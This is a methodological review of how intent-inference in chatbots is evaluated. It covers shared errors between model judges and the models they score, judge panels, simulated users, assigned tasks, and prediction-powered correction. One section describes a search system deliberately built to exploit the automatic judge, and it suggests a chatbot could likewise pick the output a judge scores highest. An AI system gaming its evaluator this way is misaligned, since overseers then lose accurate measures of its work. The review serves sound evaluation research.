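### How a judge and a model come to make the same mistakes

The hardest cause of shared errors to avoid is incomplete text. UMBRELA, the model judge that TREC used in 2024, tries to infer the search intent from a query and some passages (*UMBRELA*, 2024). If the query omits something the searcher wanted, the search system probably lacked that information too.

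Chatbot benchmarks can miss a misread request if the judge misreads it the same way as the model it scores. *Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) tested whether models satisfy every condition in a request. GPT-4o split each request into separate requirements and checked replies, including its own, against them. This is reasonable when the words state every condition, as in a request to list three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century and weren't born in England or Portugal. But from "make this shorter", GPT-4o would probably extract a requirement to cut the length. A shorter reply from GPT-4o would then pass, even if it left out something the user wanted to keep.

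Models may also fill such gaps by falling back on the same default reading. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts, which would fit this explanation. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the paper collected no human answers for comparison. It also measured similarity against answers to unrelated prompts, which is an easy standard to beat. They leave open whether the effect is real. Even if it is, similar answers don't show that the models interpreted a vague request in the same way, so the shared default reading remains a plausible guess.

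Shared training is another likely cause of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, were more likely to give the same wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. The cause is hard to establish because nobody outside the companies knows exactly which training data their models have in common.

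A judge may favour replies that resemble its own writing. Its tendency to favour its own outputs is called *self-preference*. This is difficult to measure because a judge may prefer its own text simply because the text is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. The bias can also run in either direction. In *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers differed from other judges' ratings by −38% to +90%, though the other judges are an imperfect standard because they may share biases. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), later research linked self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, which means it could extend to text by other models.

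A reply's style can affect the judge's decision only if the judge sees the reply. A researcher can prevent style from affecting the intent labels by having the judge decide whether the user meant "shorter" or "simpler" before it reads any notice, but the judge may still choose the wrong meaning.

### Shared errors on questions with known answers

The best measurements come from tasks with an answer key that doesn't depend on the judge. Kim and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this overlap probably occurred because one wrong option was more tempting than the others, which would lead people to make the same mistakes too.

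The researchers then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. This is a particular concern for anyone using an older model to test whether a newer one is better at inferring intent.

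Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. They gave 39 models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judges, adjusting the similarity for accuracy. The judges marked the open-ended answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key.

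All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation reflects real differences in accuracy, but when Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

In one case the judge reversed the ranking of two models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time.

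Those models are now old, but more capable ones seem to have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies in 400 pairs with trusted labels. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always coinciding. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

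If a judge's errors correlated at 0.56 with those of the model it scored, the model in the worked example would score about 83%. Its true accuracy is 70%, and it would score 62% if the errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues measured correlations between judges, so this estimate assumes that the errors of a judge and a similarly capable chatbot correlate as strongly as those of two judges.

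None of these studies measured intent. Their questions also generally contained the information a model needed to answer them, so the shared errors mostly came from ignorance or bias the models shared. A request that doesn't mention the tenants lacks some of that information, which gives models another reason to make the same mistake. But people may misread the request for the same reason, so a human rater wouldn't necessarily do better.

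### When judges agree with each other but not with people

A privacy study by Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, more closely resembles the grading of replies to ordinary requests. It took 90 scenarios from an existing benchmark, such as replying to an email using a history that contains private details, and had GPT-5 write one reply for each. At least five of the 94 people recruited through Prolific rated each reply for helpfulness and respect for privacy. Five models, including GPT-5, each rated every reply five times.

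| Raters of the same reply | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Participants with each other | 0.36 |
| Each model with itself over five runs | 0.88–0.98 |
| The five models with each other | 0.78 |

Each model's ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with the participants' average ratings, at 0.24 to 0.68. Averages from five people who disagree are noisy, so even an ideal judge's ratings would not correlate perfectly with them. If we treat 0.36 as the reliability of one participant's rating, a standard formula gives a maximum expected correlation of roughly 0.86. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the models' lower correlations.

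The models' consistency is also weak evidence that they judge well. When asked whether a reply respected personal privacy preferences, Qwen-3 chose "agree" for every scenario, so its answers were perfectly consistent but didn't distinguish one reply from another. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes a similar result from another study, in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with people's.

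In one scenario, Emily asks John for job-hunting tips, and GPT-5, writing as John, replies about their friend Alex's upcoming interview. Four of the five participants noticed that this didn't answer Emily. All five models rated the reply as helpful in all 25 runs and described it as directly addressing the task. Wu and colleagues found this case by looking at the scenarios where people and models differed most, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. But Emily's request was explicit, and GPT-5 didn't answer it and then rated its own reply as helpful.

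Participants were outside raters who judged scenarios the researchers gave them, not replies to their own requests, so the study can't show whether they or the models came closer to what a requester wanted. It also measured perceptions of helpfulness and privacy, so participants could reasonably disagree about, for example, whether a message should include children's names.

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), which compared 13 models with 677 people, gives a more favorable assessment of model judges. But it warns that a model that captures a general notion of privacy may not represent what individuals think. Likewise, a judge of intent might know what people usually mean by "make this shorter" and still be wrong about what the building manager meant.

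### A search system designed to please the judge

Developers can also create shared errors by building the judge's method into the system it scores. The developers of one entry in the 2024 TREC evaluation did this deliberately to exploit automatic judging. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, concluded from that evaluation that labels from the model judge UMBRELA could replace manual ones for comparing search systems. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagreed, citing that entry as part of their evidence.

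The entry collected the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary searches. It then ranked them using GPT-4o, the model UMBRELA used, which graded the documents with a prompt from earlier research on relevance judging and compared the best ones in pairs. The entry placed fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human assessors' labels.

A second, less extreme entry from the same team used a language model's relevance judgments to reorder a baseline system's results, which moved the baseline from ninth to fourth place under human assessment. Adding a judge can therefore improve a search system, so even honest developers may add one and undermine the evaluation.

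Clarke and Dietz simulated every system reordering its results according to UMBRELA's labels. Scores based on human labels consistently improved. But when UMBRELA's labels were also used for scoring, 12 systems scored above 0.95 on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect. The same systems scored 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. Among the top five systems, the two sets of scores put seven of the ten pairs in opposite orders (Kendall's tau = −0.40).

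Thomas and colleagues argue that disagreement alone doesn't show which source is wrong. This gives some reason to doubt the first entry's 28th place, since the assessors weren't the searchers and had judged only 27 queries. It is a weaker defence of the scores above 0.95, because sorting results by an answer key produces a nearly perfect score against that key, however bad the key is. Thomas and colleagues themselves compare the practice to asking a human assessor for a ranking and then using the same assessor's labels to declare that ranking better than the competition.

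A chatbot could do the equivalent by writing ten versions of the manager's notice and sending her the one a model judge scores highest. If the judge that later scores the chatbot interprets "shorter" the same way, the chatbot's score will rise even if she wanted something simpler.

### Another developer's judge, or a panel

The usual precaution is to use a judge from a different company. This prevents the judge from grading its own writing but removes only a small part of the overlap in errors. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for other similarities, having the same developer raised the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer by only 2 percentage points on one set of multiple-choice questions and 7 on another. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

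A weaker judge's errors can be less correlated with those of the models it scores. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models. But the small models were right on only about 66% of the pairs. If a judge were that accurate about intent and made independent errors, a true gap of ten points between two chatbots would appear as a gap of about three, which is much harder to detect.

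Another option is to have several judges vote. To measure how much information a panel adds, researchers calculate its effective number of votes,

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, every vote counts in full. If ρ is 1, the whole panel is worth one judge. However many judges one adds, the total can't exceed 1/ρ.

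*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families, which judged how one sentence relates to another. *SynthAVE* (2026) did the same for 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked e-commerce labels.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
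| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Effective votes measure how much independent evidence a panel provides, but they don't predict whether the panel will beat its members. *SynthAVE*'s panel outperformed every individual judge. Kohli's panel did not meaningfully beat its best member on any dataset, and on one it was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best judge. In a second experiment by Hossain and colleagues, using comparisons from a safety dataset, the three leading models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right 68%.

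A panel of model judges helps when its members have different weaknesses, but it can't correct a mistake they all make. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, far more often than equally accurate judges would have been if their errors were independent.

Agreement within a panel of model judges is weak evidence that they understand requests. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of underspecified questions about images, reports an alpha of 0.867 between four judges to help support its scoring. Two were OpenAI models and two were Gemini models, so they may well have shared errors. The paper also had four people rate whether one judge's verdicts were appropriate. This is a better check, but people who see a verdict first may go along with it. Dietz, in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calls this rubber-stamping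 and recommends that people form their own opinion before they see the model's.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. For intent at the time of asking, those labels should come from requesters. With labels from 200 requesters, the researcher in the worked example would expect 12 shared errors if the errors were independent and 40 if they overlapped completely. She could distinguish these cases with even a fairly small sample, but she would need to repeat the check for each model she scores.

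Trusted labels can also correct a judge's scores, but combining the two saves less labelling work than one might hope. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it scores, no correction method can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

### Giving the judge the requester's statement

Another approach is to tell the judge what the requester meant. The manager writes that she wants a notice that tenants learning English can follow, and the judge compares this with the model's stated interpretation or with the notice the model wrote. Jin and colleagues gave their judges the participants' notes for this purpose. The judge no longer has to infer her intent, so it can recognise a misreading that it would otherwise have made too.

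Dietz proposes a similar division of labour for grading long answers. A person decides what a good answer must contain, should contain or should avoid, and the model checks whether each point is present. The model can tidy the wording of a point but can't add new ones. This makes the grades easier to check, because each one depends on a specific point that a person wrote.

A judge may not follow a requester's statement of what she meant, even when given it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often failed to grade by the supplied answer when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The researchers had swapped in different answers to factual questions, and they caution that the failure may not carry over to other tasks. But something similar could happen when a requester uses a word unusually. If the manager says that by "shorter" she meant "simpler", a judge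 might still reward the notice with fewer words. A researcher could test for this by giving the judge two opposite statements for the same request and checking whether its preference changes.

Comparing two texts also takes some judgment, because the judge has to decide whether "easy to follow" and "written in plain English" mean the same thing. If it sees the full reply, it may still favour a familiar style. Dietz warns that a point can be so specific that no answer matches it, or so general that every answer does. Her tool shows people which answers match a point before they settle on its wording.

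Dietz has people look at systems' answers while they write their points, because it is hard to list everything that matters from scratch. This is risky for recording intent. If the manager saw answers while writing her points, she might notice that she only needs the dates and instructions, and her points would reflect her later account rather than what she meant when she asked.

This approach also brings back the cost of reaching requesters, and it does nothing for a log of old conversations with anonymous users.

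### Human raters share errors too

People can misread a request in the same way as the model they are scoring, so shared errors affect their scores just as they affect a model judge's. Thomas and colleagues call banning model judges a false solution, because it leaves the human evaluation untested. A ban also doesn't settle whether a system that relies on human experts should be allowed to compete in an evaluation by similar experts.

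People seem to share fewer errors with one another than models do. Kohli's figures for human annotators range from 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This comparison somewhat favours people because the answer key was a majority vote of human annotators. Forecasting avoids this problem because forecasts are checked against actual events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

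The strongest argument for model judges is that they are sometimes more accurate than human raters. Models matched writers' own emotion labels better than human raters did, and GPT-4 predicted Bing searchers' preferences better than Microsoft's employees did. A judge's error rate limits how far it can distort a score, even if it shares all its errors with the model it scores. A judge that correctly identified what 95% of requesters meant could misstate a model's score by at most five points.

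But no study described here shows a model judge coming close to that on underspecified requests, and at lower accuracy shared errors can matter more. The judge that is right about 80 of 100 requesters and shares all its errors with the first model scores that model at 90% and the better model, which understood 85 requesters, at 71%. A human rater who is right about only 70 requesters, but whose errors are unrelated to either model's, would score them at 58% and 64%. Both scores are far too low, but they rank the models correctly.

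## Assigned intents, simulated requesters and mixed designs

Requesters are hard to reach, and human raters and model judges can misread them without anyone noticing. A researcher can avoid these problems by deciding what the requester wants before anyone writes a request, so that nobody has to remember or infer the intent. The researcher gives a participant a card describing a goal, the participant asks a chatbot for help without showing it the card, and the researcher scores the chatbot against the goal.

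The card for the building manager's request might say that the participant manages a block of flats, that many tenants are learning English, and that all of them need to understand a notice about a new boiler. If the participant types "make this shorter", the researcher has an underspecified request and knows the intent behind it. But someone who has just read the card may well borrow its wording and type "rewrite this for people learning English", which makes the test too easy because a chatbot is unlikely to misread that request.

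She could also give half the participants this card and the other half a card about fitting the notice on one page. If people in both groups type "make this shorter", she learns that these words don't distinguish the two goals, so a model would have to ask which one the user meant or guess.

### Borrowed needs

The weakness of assigned goals is that participants don't need what they ask for. Russell and Grimes (2007), in *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks*, measured how much this changes people's behaviour. In autumn 2005, 401 people in the United States were paid to do a series of searches at home, without knowing that Google was running the study. Some tasks were assigned, such as finding the address of the grocery store nearest to a given postcode. For others, people chose something they wanted to find and, before starting, wrote down what they hoped to do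 with it.

| Average per task | Own tasks | Assigned tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 287 seconds | 154 seconds |
| Different queries | 1.36 | 1.83 |
| Further queries sharing a word with the first | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Uses of the back button | 3.08 | 1.5 |

People spent nearly twice as long on their own tasks as on assigned ones but tried fewer queries. They kept returning to the same page of results and exploring more of it. Russell and Grimes think people were more engaged in their own tasks, whereas someone with no interest in an assigned topic might accept any plausible answer. People may also have worked out what would satisfy them as they searched. Their own goals were looser, such as "find a leather jacket", while one assigned goal was to find a man's watch as a gift for under $200.

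This looseness is a problem for scoring intent. A card gives every participant a definite goal, so a benchmark built from cards can't show how a model treats people who haven't yet decided what they want. Russell and Grimes also point out that the assigned descriptions gave people many more search terms to use, as a card about tenants learning English would.

Part of the difference may come from what people were searching for. The assigned tasks covered local businesses, products and images, while people could choose anything for their own tasks. However, each kind of assigned task took less time on average than the self-chosen tasks. The self-chosen searches weren't entirely natural either, since people had to think of one on request. Their ordinary searches might differ from the assigned ones even more.

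Unrepresentative tasks can lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about a system. Thomas and colleagues describe how several teams in TREC's early web evaluations tried using the links between pages and concluded that links didn't help. Links are extremely useful in web search, but TREC's tasks and relevance criteria didn't reflect how people used the web. Researchers at the University of North Carolina, who have been collecting the search tasks assigned in published experiments, similarly note that a finding may hold for one set of tasks, but nobody knows which other tasks it applies to.

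Russell and Grimes recommend adding self-chosen tasks whenever a study is about whole search sessions, and keeping assigned tasks for testing particular features. A chatbot researcher could similarly have each participant bring one request of their own and act out an assigned one. If people leave much more out of their own requests, scores on the assigned requests will be too high.

### Giving the card to a model

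Hiring people to act out assigned goals takes time, so many benchmarks use a language model to write the user's side of the conversation from a written goal. Researchers can generate as many conversations as they want this way, each with a known goal, but the score then also depends on how the model playing the user behaves.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested simulated requesters on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service. A model plays the customer and is given a task, such as returning an item. The agent succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the correct state and tells the customer everything the task requires. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer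 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reader could easily mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

They then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. To choose these, they ran each task five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks that the agent never completed, three that it completed once, and so on up to five times. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50%. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%.

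These averages are close, but the errors for some groups of tasks are larger and go in both directions. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three runs out of five. Chance may account for some of this, because each figure covers only three tasks, and an agent with a reasonable chance of completing a task can still fail it five times in a row.

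The simulation was also less accurate for some people than for others. With white speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, and the average gap between people and simulated customers across the six levels of difficulty was 11.7 percentage points. With Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded 39.4% of the time, and the average gap was 20.3 points.

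Simulated customers also changed the apparent cause of failures. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones, and the user alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. An engineer who saw only the simulations might improve how the agent carries out instructions and neglect how it handles unclear requests. The failures blamed on users also show a general weakness of assigned goals, since the answer key records what the card says even if a participant misreads it.

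In a larger comparison, an agent mostly did better with simulated customers than with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions.

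The agent's task was probably easier with simulated customers because they volunteered more information. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a simulated customer opens with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a real one just asks for help with a return "under Sarah". Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Volunteering so much is especially damaging to a test of intent inference because it removes the gaps that the model is supposed to fill. If a simulated building manager mentioned her tenants in her first message, the test would not show how the model handles "make this shorter" without that information. A simulator might also omit only what another model would assume anyway, which would be a form of shared error.

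Better instructions may not be enough to fix this. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some features of its messages became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on an index from 0 to 100. They tried this on only 50 tasks, and other prompts might work better.

They also found that knowing the requester's goal doesn't guarantee a correct score. The researcher still needs a good rule for deciding whether the reply meets that goal. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some people may have missed the agent's mistakes, and later audits found faults in the benchmark.

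In both studies, the people were also acting out assigned goals, so neither shows how simulators compare with customers who have needs of their own. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) comes closer by using ordinary conversations from WildChat. It compares users' actual next messages with those a simulator wrote at the same point, after the assistant had either challenged or endorsed the user's position. The main simulator, a GPT model, varied its pushback between the two cases far less than real users did and tended to restate its request. It objected mostly when the assistant was wrong, and even corrected the position it was supposed to hold.

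Three other simulators behaved more like real users, so the problem depends partly on the choice of model. Showing the main simulator real examples didn't help, but a prompt limiting its knowledge did. Such a prompt might also make a simulated building manager more realistic, since it would otherwise draw on more knowledge of writing for English learners than most building managers have.

### Average users and particular users

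Simulators can be better at predicting which assistant people will prefer overall than at representing any one person. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had 530 people from 52 countries each talk to four models and rank them. GPT-4o then played each participant, using a profile that included their demographics and their own description of their values. The models' overall popularity with simulated users correlated at 0.98 with their popularity among real ones, and the order was the same. (With only four models, a high correlation is less impressive than it sounds.)

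However, the simulator picked a participant's favourite model only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Letting it read the participant's real conversations raised this to 40.1%. People weren't perfectly consistent either, but the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first 68.8% of the time. The order of the models also strongly biased the simulator, which ranked the first one best in 44.9% of cases and the last one best in 7.2%. The study measured preference, not intent, but an answer key for intent has to be right about individuals, and the simulator predicted individuals' choices poorly.

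Newer simulators may do better. The simulator in *KnowSim* (2026) tracks what the simulated user knows. It matched the direction of people's rankings in 53 of 72 comparisons and was most reliable for novices. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compared specially trained simulators with simulators that had only a prompt. When both kinds rated 909 human conversations, the trained simulators' ratings correlated better with the users' own. Both results concern rankings or satisfaction rather than intent.

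*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) proposes judging a simulator by training an assistant with it and then testing the assistant with real people. It also suggests testing assistants on several simulators when people aren't available. Zhou and colleagues agree that consistent results across simulators are reassuring but can't replace a human check. They recommend having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order as they did with simulators.

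Such a check needn't be very expensive. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour for sessions averaging 52 minutes, or about £5,500 for all 530 people, before any recruitment fees. Running the study would have cost more, but many research groups could afford to pay 50 or 100 people.

### Correcting cheap labels with a few requesters

A researcher can also combine many cheap labels with a small number of requester labels, and use the small sample to measure the errors in the cheap labels. Suppose a model judge passes 82% of a chatbot's replies to 1,000 requests. On 100 other requests, the requesters say whether the reply acted on what they meant. The judge passes 80 of these 100 replies and the requesters pass 68. Since the judge's pass rate was 12 points too high on this sample, the researcher subtracts 12 from 82 and estimates that requesters would pass 70% of the 1,000 replies.

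Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this method, which takes its name from the paper. For an average, it works like this:

corrected estimate = judge's rate on the large sample − (judge's rate on the small sample − requesters' rate on the small sample)

The corrected estimate has two sources of uncertainty. The researcher has measured the judge's errors on only n requests, and the judge's pass rate on only N. Its standard error is

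√(variance of the judge's errors / n + variance of the judge's verdicts / N)

where an error counts as +1 if the judge wrongly passes a reply, −1 if it wrongly fails one, and 0 if it agrees with the requester. If the judge wrongly passes 16 of the 100 replies and wrongly fails 4, the variance of its errors is 0.20 − 0.12², or about 0.186. The variance of its verdicts on the large sample is 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.148. The standard error is therefore √(0.186/100 + 0.148/1,000), which is about 4.5 percentage points.

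The 100 requester labels alone would give an estimate of 68%, with a standard error of √(0.68 × 0.32/100), or about 4.7 points. Adding the judge's 1,000 verdicts improved precision about as much as nine more requester labels would have. Even a million verdicts would reduce the standard error only to 4.3 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of requester labels. The uncorrected estimate of 82% would be wrong despite its standard error of 1.2 points.

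The judge's labels help more when they track the requesters' labels more closely. In the next table, requesters again pass 68 of 100 replies, and the judge passes about the same share of replies in the large and small samples.

| Judge's errors on the 100 replies | Standard error | Requester labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 wrongly passed, 1 wrongly failed | 2.5 points | about 360 |
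| 16 wrongly passed, 4 wrongly failed | 4.5 points | about 110 |
| 20 wrongly passed, 8 wrongly failed | 5.3 points | about 80 |

In the last row, using the judge makes the estimate less precise than the 100 requester labels alone. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, addresses this problem by adjusting the method to the quality of the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the adjustment as a weight, λ, on the cheap labels. In the example, the weighted estimate is

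68% + λ × (82% − 80%)

With λ = 1 the formula gives the earlier 70%, and with λ = 0 it gives the requesters' 68%. The judge's pass rate was two points higher on the large sample, which suggests that the chatbot did slightly better there, and λ sets how much of that difference is added to the requesters' figure. The best weight here is about 0.55, which gives an estimate of 69% with a standard error of about 4.1 points, roughly what 130 requester labels alone would give.

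Even with the best weight, a judge that agrees with 80 of 100 requesters removes little uncertainty. To halve the standard error, a judge with the correct overall pass rate would have to agree with about 94 of every 100 requesters, and the researcher would need an almost unlimited supply of its verdicts, but a judge that good would need little correction. The small sample of requester labels mainly helps by removing the judge's 12-point bias, though those labels could have given an unbiased estimate without the judge.

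The correction also assumes that the small sample represents the rest. In the basic version of the method, the labelled and unlabelled requests are random draws from the same population, though Angelopoulos and colleagues also extend it to some cases where they differ. Chouldechova and Mease lost about half of their queries to non-response, and requesters who agree to answer questions may explain themselves more clearly than those who don't. If the judge's scores are 12 points too high for the people who answered but 25 points too high for everyone in the large sample, the corrected figure will be 70% when the true figure for the large sample is near 57%. The standard error doesn't include this bias, because it covers only random variation.

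The method also assumes that the researcher chose the judge without using the small sample, so she should use other requester labels to choose its prompt.

The correction is also better suited to measuring one chatbot than to comparing two. If separate groups of 100 requesters judge each chatbot, and each estimate has a standard error of 4.5 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Only a gap of more than 12 points would be clearly distinguishable from chance. The method also doesn't identify which of the other 1,000 requests the chatbot misread. Any mistakes in the requesters' own reports carry over into the estimate, so the ceiling on scores still applies.

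### The designs compared

The table compares these designs with those that rely on a single source.

| Design | What the researcher observes | Main error | Cost | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester label before the reply | What people say they want when they ask | Having to explain a request can change it, and some people have no definite intent | High, because it needs live users and interrupts them | Did the model infer what this person wanted? |
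| Requester's later account | What people say they meant after a reply or some time later | Memory mixes with what they learned from the reply | High, because someone has to reach them again | Did the assistant help in the end? |
| Human outside raters | What readers take the request to mean | Readers lack the same facts and make the same mistakes | Moderate, and possible with old logs | Did the model misread the words? |
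| Model judge | What another model takes the request to mean | The judge may share errors with the model it scores | Very low | Which of many versions deserve a closer look? |
| Several readings per request | How far raters' interpretations vary | Raters can all miss the right reading | Several times that of a single label | Should the model have asked a question? |
| Assigned goal | How people word a request for a goal the researcher chose | The need is borrowed, and the card can supply the words | Moderate, mostly participants' pay | Can the model recover a known goal from what people type? |
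| Simulated requester | How a model words and pursues a chosen goal | Simulators are too explicit and cooperative | Very low | Does a new version fail in ways worth checking with people? |
| Cheap labels corrected with requester labels | The cheap source's average error on a small sample | The sample may not represent the rest | That of the requester sample, plus a little | What share of all requesters did the model understand? |
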